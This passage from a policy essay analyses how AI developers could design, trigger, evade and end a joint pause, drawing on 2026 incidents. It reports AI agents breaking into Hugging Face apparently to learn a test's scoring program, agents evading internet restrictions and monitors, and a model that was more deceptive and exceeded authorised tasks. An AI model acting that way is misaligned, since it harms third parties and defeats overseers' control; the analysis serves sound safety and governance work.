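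TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The older model had earned its score with the standard set-up, with which Astra scored 62.7%. That was still an enormous improvement, of 54.9 points. But if the developers' trigger had been a jump of 60 points between models, half of them might have thought it had fired.

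OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in July, when its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for the same two features. OpenAI also put the 99.9% figure near the top of its announcement of Astra. Companies currently want high scores. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's time horizons. If a high score could stop a company's work, the company would presumably favour the stricter set-up.

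The strongest set-up is usually the right one for a trigger, because someone who stole the model, or the developer's own staff, could use it too. But evaluators would need the developer's help to find it, and results would be harder to compare between companies. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is a good compromise if the clause specifies which one counts.

### Faulty tests

Even a carefully checked test can contain many mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem, for example, required a function name that was not in its description.

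About 82 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. A model that solved all the rest would score about 84%, so a trigger at 90% might never fire. Scores could also be too high, because every frontier model OpenAI checked had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

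FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems and announced a corrected set. In the hardest tier, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

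A correction can therefore set off a trigger by itself. Suppose the trigger is 60% on the hardest tier, and a model has solved 25 of the original 50 problems. If the 7 removed problems were all among its failures, its score rises from 50% to 58%. If 3 of its answers to the 12 corrected problems were also wrongly marked as failures, its score becomes 28 out of 43, or 65%, and everyone must stop. In the month between the warning and the correction, nobody can say with confidence whether the trigger has been met.

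Keeping the problems secret prevents models from training on the answers, but it also keeps outsiders from finding the errors. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the rest. A test that can stop OpenAI's competitors should not give OpenAI an advantage, though such access might be acceptable for an ordinary benchmark. Using several unrelated tests would limit the damage from any one of them, but it would cost more and give developers more results to argue about.

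### Test scores and real work

A test can be free of mistakes and still give a false alarm if it measures the wrong thing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly supports him. In October, the company estimated that its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is far short of a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a working week. METR's new evaluations also support him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

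Naam's argument is strongest against using time horizons to predict when AI will replace researchers. It matters less for hacking, because models are best at tasks with clear results, and an attacker can easily tell whether a break-in has worked. Developers could add messy, realistic tasks to the trigger, but people would have to judge the answers, which is slower and more open to bias.

### What a leading developer could do

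A leader that wants to continue can delay an alarm in many ways, such as keeping its best model internal. Anthropic had three internal models when METR investigated it, as described earlier, although there is no evidence that it was avoiding a trigger. A company may also hold back a model because it is expensive to run, unfinished or unsafe. Unannounced tests of internal models would make hiding them much less useful, but would also interrupt the company's work and increase the risk of leaks.

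Developers can also publish their test results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, which summarises a model's tests, until 16 April. A three-week delay would use up much of the warning time in the earlier examples. A joint agreement could require results within a fixed number of days after training ends and treat a missed deadline as an alarm, but then an honest developer whose testing software broke down would sometimes make everyone pause unnecessarily.

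If the developer runs the tests itself, it can choose which results to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on a popular chatbot ranking before it launched Llama 4. Meta was looking for a high score, but a developer trying to avoid a pause could use the same method to get a low one. Suppose a model's true score on a capabilities index is 172, and each test has an independent standard error of 2 points. If the developer runs five tests and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 169.7. At 15 points of progress a year, this hides about eight weeks of progress.

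Registering every test in advance would prevent this, but a developer could still make only a half-hearted effort to get the best out of its model. Outside evaluators can repeat the test with their own software, though they will know the model less well. (Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.)

Measures of a company's own research are especially easy to move. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An even split between the two kinds of task would give a success rate of 52%, while four coding tasks for every monitoring task would give 36% with the same agents. A developer could therefore stay below a 50% trigger by assigning harder work.

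The signal could be distorted unintentionally. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI itself warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. A fixed set of tasks would solve this problem only until it no longer resembled the company's real work. Surveys are no safer from distortion. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees told METR the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. They might give a lower figure if a high one could halt their own project.

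A developer could also split one advance into several releases. Suppose a waiting period applies to any model that scores at least 5 points more than the developer's previous one. A developer with a 9-point improvement could release three models, each 3 points better than the last, and never have to wait. The rule could instead compare each model with the best one from six months earlier. But at the recent rate of progress, scores rise by about 7 points in six months, so the threshold would have to be higher, and a sudden 5-point jump might then not trigger the wait.

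The company may also be able to influence what outsiders publish. METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change any conclusions. A certifier that could announce a bare verdict without the company's permission, as suggested earlier, would avoid this problem.

A developer that interprets its own threshold can do so in its own favor without breaking any rule. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that Anthropic said in August it did not believe its models had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's later estimate was too uncertain to prove the company wrong, but a company with so much at stake should not judge a close case itself.

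Companies sometimes report against their apparent interest. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi praises OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. The admission is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of how OpenAI would act under a joint pause, because OpenAI could still release the model.

### What rivals and governments could do

A trailing developer that wanted to stop the leader could test the leader's public model with the strongest possible set-up and publish the result as proof of danger. It could also leak the answers to an important test and wait for the leader's next model to learn them. Both examples are hypothetical. A certifier could guard against them by repeating any rival's test before accepting the result, but this would delay a genuine alarm by a week or more. Fines for false reports would deter dishonest rivals but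 might also deter honest ones with incomplete evidence.

A government may want to suppress an alarm if its companies are ahead, or provoke one if they are behind. Argentina shows how a government can interfere with a numerical trigger. It had issued securities that paid investors extra when its economy grew quickly, and for 2013 the required growth was about 3.2%. The government first estimated growth at 4.9%. It then changed the base year of its statistics, announced growth of 3% and paid nothing. An English court ruled in 2023 that Argentina had calculated the figure incorrectly under the terms of the securities and owed investors about €1.3 billion.

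Money could still compensate the investors after a nine-year wait for a ruling, but in that time rivals that should have paused would have built several generations of models. The developers could freeze the method of calculation when they sign and allow changes only by unanimous consent. Mistakes in the method could then persist, because any one company could block a correction that made a pause more likely. The developers could also choose a certifier that no single government controls, though governments might then be less willing to share secret evidence about cyberattacks or weapons.

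### When everyone sees the threshold coming

Companies can react to a trigger before it is met. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter American export controls, which the United States imposed that October. AI developers that expected a pause might similarly rush to finish their training runs, perhaps with less safety testing.

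In the earlier example, a threshold 5 points above today's best score gave developers four months' warning. If each developer expects the others to hurry, and together they raise the pace from 15 points a year to 20, the warning shrinks to three months. The leader might instead stop releasing models once the index is just below the threshold. The index would then stay flat while the leader's internal models kept improving, and outsiders could mistake this for a successful slowdown.

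Banks provide a clearer example of a trigger that affects what it measures. Some banks issue bonds that convert into shares when the bank gets into trouble. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) studies bonds that convert when the bank's share price falls to a set level. But the share price itself depends on whether investors expect the conversion.

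For example, a small bank might have 100 shares and a trigger price of $5. It owes $300 on the bonds, which would convert into 100 new shares. Its assets are worth $900 after its other debts are paid. If investors expect no conversion, each share is worth ($900 − $300) / 100 = $6, and the trigger does not fire. If they expect conversion, each share is worth $900 / 200 = $4.50, and the trigger fires. Either expectation would prove correct, so the same bank's bonds could convert or not depending on what investors believe.

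With different terms, neither expectation can be correct. Suppose the bonds would convert into only 20 new shares, and the assets are worth $700. Without conversion, the shares are worth $4 each, which is low enough to trigger conversion. With conversion, they are worth $5.83, which is too high to trigger it. Sundaresan and Wang show that the price has a single consistent value only if conversion at the trigger transfers no wealth between shareholders and bondholders, which in this example requires 60 new shares. But then conversion can't punish the shareholders for letting the bank take excessive risks.

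A joint pause would transfer a lot of wealth between developers, so their share prices and betting markets would be bad triggers. Test scores are safer because investors' expectations don't directly change them, although developers can still alter what they train and release.

Most real bonds of this kind use a bank's accounts instead of its share price. This avoids the circularity, but accounts can be slow to show a crisis. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, its latest reported capital ratio was about 14%, twice the level that would have triggered its bonds. Swiss regulators instead ordered about 16 billion francs of bonds wiped out, and investors were still fighting that order in court years later.

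Unpredictable testing dates and access to internal models would make it harder for developers to time a release around the trigger. Developers could also agree that any model finished in the 60 days before an alarm must stay unreleased, so that nobody gains by rushing to finish one. This rule would be unfair to a company that had planned its release a year earlier. Limits that tighten gradually as scores approach the threshold would reduce the reward for staying just below it, but each limit would need its own measurement and could cause a separate dispute.

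### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A trigger that is very hard to manipulate may also be slow. In 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to help poor countries fight epidemics, and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met precise conditions. For a coronavirus, the outbreak had to last at least 12 weeks, cause enough deaths, spread between countries and still be growing. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, used World Health Organization data to calculate whether the conditions were met.

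The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. On 17 April, 11 weeks later, AIR Worldwide confirmed that the outbreak had met the bonds' conditions for a payout, which came to $195.84 million. By then, more than 130,000 people had died. The trigger had worked exactly as written, so the problem was in its design.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing when Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020, because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The bank later dropped plans for a second issue.

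The conditions protected investors, who wouldn't have bought the bonds if a brief local outbreak or an official's opinion could cost them everything. Developers would want similar protection from a false alarm. But a 12-week wait would use up most of a four-month warning before anyone started the calculation.

The World Bank's programme also had a smaller pool of cash that it could release on looser criteria, which paid about $60 million towards the Ebola response that the bonds had not funded. AI developers could copy this arrangement by letting a certifier order a few days of restrictions based on early evidence, while keeping the stricter conditions for a long pause. The certifier would sometimes be wrong, and every company would lobby it, but a mistaken restriction would last days instead of months.

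## What developers do after the signal, and when they resume

Even a few days of restrictions could leave one developer unaffected and set another back a great deal, depending on what each was about to do. Developers are more likely to agree on the terms of a pause before the signal appears, while none of them knows who would lose most.

### What stops, who stops and how fast

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can pause and resume different kinds of work separately. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided which workloads could resume one by one. Safety and alignment work moved to the new, better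 isolated environments first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

This approach suits a company repairing a known fault. But rivals could not follow hundreds of separate decisions, so a joint promise would need a few broad categories, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use and release.

Testing is the most awkward category, because a complete ban on using the newest models would also ban the tests that could end the pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. But the company then tested its defences by having teams of AI agents attack them. The drafters could allow safety work on isolated computers and require a record of every run. Some of that work would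 still help the company commercially, because a model that is more honest about its mistakes is also a better product.

The invented clause gives signatories 72 hours to stop. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in those 72 hours. A much shorter deadline seems practical, because training software regularly saves a model's progress.

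OpenAI's internal rule is much faster. If the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The commitment must also specify which developers stop. If only those with similar models must stop, the others can catch up. On an index that rises by 15 points a year, a company 10 points behind would close about a quarter of the gap during a 60-day pause. If every developer must stop, small companies will lose time over a danger that their own models could not cause.

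### One date, different losses

Suppose three companies stop all training and releases on the same day, for 60 days. The figures are invented.

| Company | Position when the pause starts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has just released a model and will start its next training run in 75 days | None |
| B | Is halfway through a training run on chips that cost $3 million a day | $180 million, if the chips stand idle |
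| C | Will release a finished model in 10 days and expects it to earn $10 million a day | $500 million in delayed or lost sales |

A may even gain, because its model will not have to compete with C's new one for another 50 days. B can reduce its loss by using the chips to serve customers or do safety research. C loses most, so it has the strongest reason to dispute the danger. It is also the most likely of the three to have built the model that triggered the signal, and so to have the best evidence about that danger.

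If each company is equally likely to be in any of these positions when the alarm sounds, each expects to lose about $227 million, so they might all accept the same terms. But a few weeks before an alarm, they would know their positions, and C would probably refuse.

The companies could share the burden more evenly by delaying every planned training start and release by 60 days. A would then begin training in 135 days, and C would release its model in 70. But a company could claim an earlier planned date than its real one. To prevent this, each company could give the certifier its schedule every month, before anyone knew whether there would be an alarm.

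### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, every developer saw the same alarming event, although none had promised to respond. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

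OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. If a joint pause had depended on OpenAI's report, it would have begun at least a week after the attack.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, it also said that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it slowed that model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. But Anthropic had held back a model earlier that year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from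 February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

The costs are hard to judge from outside. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. At $2 per chip per hour, a very large training run on 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, so the investigation would have cost about as much as one to three days of such a run. Leaving that many chips idle for two weeks would cost $67 million, though OpenAI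 presumably found other uses for many of its chips.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

On 20 September, OpenAI began another pause after an agent got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The public learned of the pause five days later, and early reports differed about its cause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described the pause as following the disclosure of several incidents from the summer. IANS attributed it to the agent that had contacted the chatbot, as OpenAI later did. Under a joint commitment, rivals would have needed to know which event had prompted the pause.

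OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A rival that had paused alongside OpenAI and waited for the announcement could have lost three weeks of training.

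During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". But OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

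### Did anyone stop because a rival had?

Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models after the Hugging Face attack. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta also held back a model, although Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

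Other launches went ahead. Meta released an open-weight model, which anyone can download, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Two days later xAI, now part of SpaceX, released a new Grok model, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). Google announced its next frontier model, with access restricted at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

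| Date (2026) | Company | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Announces that its agents broke into Hugging Face | KTVU |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Discloses that Claude broke into three organisations | KTVU |
| 5 August | Meta | Discloses that Muse broke into another company | KTVU |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slows Astra's development and release | Axios |
| 10 August | Meta | Releases Muse Glimmer | Hindustan Times |
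| 12 August | xAI | Releases Grok 4.6 | 9to5Mac |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reports a two-week training pause, with its largest planned run still on hold | OpenAI |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarts that run | OpenAI |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Reports halted cyber evaluations and paused training environments | Anthropic |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra | Axios |
| 12 September | Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google | Their leaders endorse a slower pace | Berkowitz |
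| 15 September | Meta | Zuckerberg cites the delay of a Muse model | ETV Bharat |
| 18 September | Google | Discloses that Gemini broke into three companies in May | KTVU |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Begins an 11-day pause | The Tribune |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 | Tech Trenches |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Rai |
| 28 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Asianet Newsable |
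| 30 September | Google | Announces Gemini 4 Argon | Business Today |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes training | The Straits Times |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Tells investors that it has delayed pretraining its next model | Tech Trenches |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Tech Trenches |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announces a 14-day wait, a pretraining delay and a hold on general releases | Parekh |

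Nothing in this record shows a developer pausing because a rival had. Anthropic released two models during OpenAI's September pause, Opus 5.5 before the public knew of the pause and Sonnet 5.5 three days after the news broke. Google announced another model during the same period. We can't tell from these launches whether either company was training new models at the time, but neither seems to have announced a matching pause.

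Companies did copy one another's less demanding steps. Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, as described earlier. Anthropic's July disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's and followed a review of 141,000 evaluation runs, which OpenAI's announcement may well have prompted. The press can also create pressure. KTVU reports that Google disclosed its break-ins after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

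Amodei thinks developers copy one another's safety practices to compete for recruits. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for something like publishing a risk report. But the process is slow if rivals need to stop within days, and pausing capability work may make a company less attractive to some recruits.

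The events broadly fit the earlier game, in which developers ignore even an accurate alarm if they expect their rivals to continue. But the events are a weak test of conditional commitments, because nobody had agreed beforehand that an attack like this would count as a signal. Several companies also found problems of their own, so similar responses may have had separate causes.

OpenAI paused alone twice to repair faults in its own systems. Further break-ins would have hurt OpenAI itself, so these pauses don't show that developers are unafraid of falling behind. OpenAI wrote in September that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. A joint pause is harder for a company, because it must sometimes stop when its own systems seem to be working well.

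### Anthropic's steps in November

In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, according to Berkowitz. Two days later, Altman wrote that companies should first do what they could on their own, but that slowing the pace did not mean stopping. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that he expected safety cases and monitoring to impose significant costs.

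Anthropic's announcement on 30 November was a clearer response to Sacks' challenge. It combined the pretraining delay of at least six weeks with the hold on general releases until misuse classifiers improve, and added the 14-day wait. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it during those 14 days for research meant to make later models more capable, but safety and security researchers can still use it.

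Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that the pretraining delay could grow longer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

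Acting before an incident makes sense, because a developer that waits for one has failed to prevent it. But without a stated trigger, rivals cannot tell what would make Anthropic delay again, and they cannot treat this delay as a response to anything they did.

The 14-day wait would probably not slow research much. If a new model would let researchers work 20% faster than they do with the old one, they could do 14 days' work in about 11.7 days, so the wait would delay them by about 2.3 days. If it would double their speed, the delay would be a week. The wait is mainly useful because it gives Anthropic time to examine a model before relying on it. However, as Tech Trenches points out, the company itself decides which research counts as safety work.

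The delay to pretraining is longer, and Amodei considers six weeks substantial in such a close race. The delay didn't stop the company from selling its existing products, including the models it had released earlier in November.

### Who says the danger is over

Hardly any of the year's calls to slow down said how a pause would end. Anthropic's June report said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what lifts it and who decides. Hahn objects in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that the report specified none of these. He asks what alignment research must achieve, and how well people must understand a model's internals, before work resumes. He argues that a pause without such conditions is only a deferral.

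His criticism still mostly applied at the end of November. OpenAI focused on whether people can monitor a model, which narrows the question, but it did not set a pass mark. Anthropic's hold on releases lasts until the misuse classifiers improve, but the company did not say by how much. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a similar gap in Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible, because Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find that out.

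OpenAI decided for itself when to end its pauses. In September it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, its test agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used. The Tribune reports that OpenAI then said it had found no way for agents to "trivially exploit" a route to the internet while hiding from its monitors.

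That is useful evidence, but the word "trivially" means an agent might still succeed with more effort. OpenAI also told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the vulnerabilities from their review that affected its production safeguards, but neither organization had verified the fixes.

The August pause is a further reason for caution. OpenAI restarted its large run after adding new safety and security requirements, but 23 days later it had to pause again because of the agent that reached the chatbot. The new requirements may have prevented other incidents, but the episode shows that a developer can sincerely believe it has fixed a problem and still have missed something important.

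An independent certifier could judge the repairs instead. A court might also require outside approval. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general has asked for an order barring OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification.

### A fixed date or a safety test

The simplest condition for ending a pause is a fixed date, because every company knows when it may restart and nobody has to judge whether the work is good enough. But the danger may still be there on that date, and companies may spend the pause preparing to race as soon as it ends.

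A safety test is more closely related to the danger. Under the invented clause, a signatory may resume when its monitoring system catches at least 95 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. A system that catches only 90% of attempts on average has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the signatory can repeat the test every week with new planted attempts, that system has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 12 weeks, even if it never improves.

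The Board could prevent this by limiting retries or using a bigger test. With 1,000 planted attempts and a pass mark of 950, a system that catches 90% would have almost no chance of passing. But a bigger test would take longer to prepare, and evaluators might struggle to invent so many realistic attempts.

The clause also allows each company to resume separately. This rewards a company that invests in safety, but the others may fear its head start and press for an easier test. If they must all wait until everyone passes, the slowest company holds up the rest. Suppose each has a 30% chance of passing in any month. After six months, a given company has a 12% chance of not having passed, but the chance that at least one of three companies has not passed is 31%. A trailing company that benefited from the delay might not try very hard to pass.

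A pause could last far longer if the test were difficult. A company with a 5% chance of passing each month would have a 74% chance of still being paused after six months. That may be the right result if the danger is real and nobody knows how to deal with it. But companies that expect an endless pause may refuse to sign, or may resume without permission.

One compromise combines a minimum length for the pause, a safety test and a review date. The drafters would have to decide what happens if the reviewers cannot agree. Opponents must persuade the reviewers to end the pause if it continues by default, but only have to block its renewal if it lapses by default. The snapback clause in the Iran deal shows how much the default can matter, because sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

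### Restarting in stages

Developers can also resume gradually. While its largest run was on hold in August, OpenAI did smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards. If something goes wrong in a small run, the developer can stop before building a more capable model. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the larger run.

OpenAI released Astra in stages too. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities first, then extend access to more people doing defensive security work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while Sol tried in 56% of tests. These results support a cautious release, but the simulation tested for a failure OpenAI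 already knew about, and the next failure may look different.

A trial with few users can find common problems but may miss rare ones. Suppose testers use a model 10,000 times without a serious incident. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If the public then used it 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 incidents a day. Each stage should therefore involve many more uses than the one before, with enough time between stages for problems to appear.

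Developers making a joint commitment would need to specify what each stage of release allows and what evidence a developer must show before moving to the next. Otherwise, one company's limited trial could be much larger than another's full release. Releasing a model in stages reduces the pressure to end a pause early, because a developer can earn some money from the model while still gathering evidence.

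### Pressure to resume

That pressure can be strong. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, and it now has to manage Wall Street's expectations while accepting what Amodei calls "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company.

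Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of its announcement, according to Parekh. But Tech Trenches points out that a major index provider was adding the company at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy its shares. The rise is therefore poor evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause, especially one that stopped sales.

Governments may also want development to resume. After OpenAI's September pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He puts that lead at roughly six to twelve months, so a complete six-week stop would use up 12–23% of it if Chinese developers continued at full speed. A pause designed around this limit might have to end before the safety work was finished.

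Employees paid partly in shares have a financial reason to oppose a pause. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and owns $4 million of company stock. If a pause lowers the share price by 10%, the engineer loses the equivalent of a year's salary. Employees who build more capable models may also lose their usual work, and could threaten to leave together. A company that expects such opposition may avoid calling a pause.

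The company could pay these employees more in cash and buy back some of their shares. It could also give every researcher a safety project to join if a pause began, or offer long paid leave to people whose skills did not fit. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to plan its finances for a pause in training. Moving capability staff to safety work, as it did in November, may also make a later pause less disruptive, because those people will already have other work.

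If only one company stops, its engineers can leave to do the same work at a rival. A joint pause removes that option at every company that signed, so a developer may find it easier to keep its staff if its competitors stop too. Engineers could still join a company outside the agreement or start their own.

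## Penalties, contracts and competition law

A developer that kept working through a joint pause could hire engineers from the companies that had stopped, win their customers and take the lead. A penalty has to outweigh these gains. A signatory that broke the invented clause would lose $2 billion, but a developer that broke any of its real promises would lose nothing close to that. American courts might even punish developers under competition law for keeping a promise to pause together.

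### Resignations, bad publicity and rivals that resume

The weakest penalty is a damaged reputation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Leike joined Anthropic the same month, and OpenAI kept releasing models. A company loses some expertise through a resignation like this, but it also no longer has to face someone who might have objected to the next broken promise.

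Departures can still attract attention. Huamani and Chan report that the leading companies agreed on a slower pace in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning. Investors seem more forgiving. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and in November it raised $81 billion. This isn't quite a test of whether damage to a company's reputation works as a penalty, because Anthropic changed its policy openly. A company caught secretly training a model during a pause would presumably suffer more.

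Rivals can also punish a cheat by resuming work themselves. In the earlier game, suppose the danger is real and A continues while B pauses, so A gets 3 and B gets 0. If B resumes, both get 1. The threat is believable because B gains a point by carrying it out, and A loses 2. But resuming also adds to the danger that the pause was meant to reduce, and it leaves both with less than the 4 they would have got if the pause had held.

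With more companies, the penalty is even more wasteful. If one of six developers cheats and the other five resume, six companies are doing dangerous work instead of one. The threat could also fail when the danger is greatest. If the other five would rather stay paused than resume, the cheat would know they were bluffing.

The five could instead keep their pause and refuse to sell the cheat any computing power. This would hurt the cheat without restarting the race, but only if some of the five owned data centres the cheat needed. The refusal would also be a group boycott, which American courts sometimes treat as harshly as price-fixing.

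### How large a deposit must be

A forfeited deposit punishes the cheat and leaves the pause in place. Suppose a company gains G by secretly working through a pause, and inspectors have a probability p of proving the breach. If the company then forfeits a deposit D, its expected loss is pD. Cheating doesn't pay if:

pD ≥ G, or D ≥ G / p

If the gain from a breach is $2 billion and the chance of detection is 40%, the deposit must be at least $5 billion. The $2 billion escrow in the invented clause would deter only breaches that gain up to $800 million. Better inspection that raised the chance of detection to 80% would halve the necessary deposit to $2.5 billion.

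Inspectors could also accuse an honest company by mistake. If the chance of this is q, an honest company loses qD on average, and the condition becomes D ≥ G / (p − q). With a 5% chance of a mistaken finding, the deposit rises to about $5.7 billion, and an honest company's expected loss is $286 million each time. Few boards would accept that, so the agreement would need a good appeals process.

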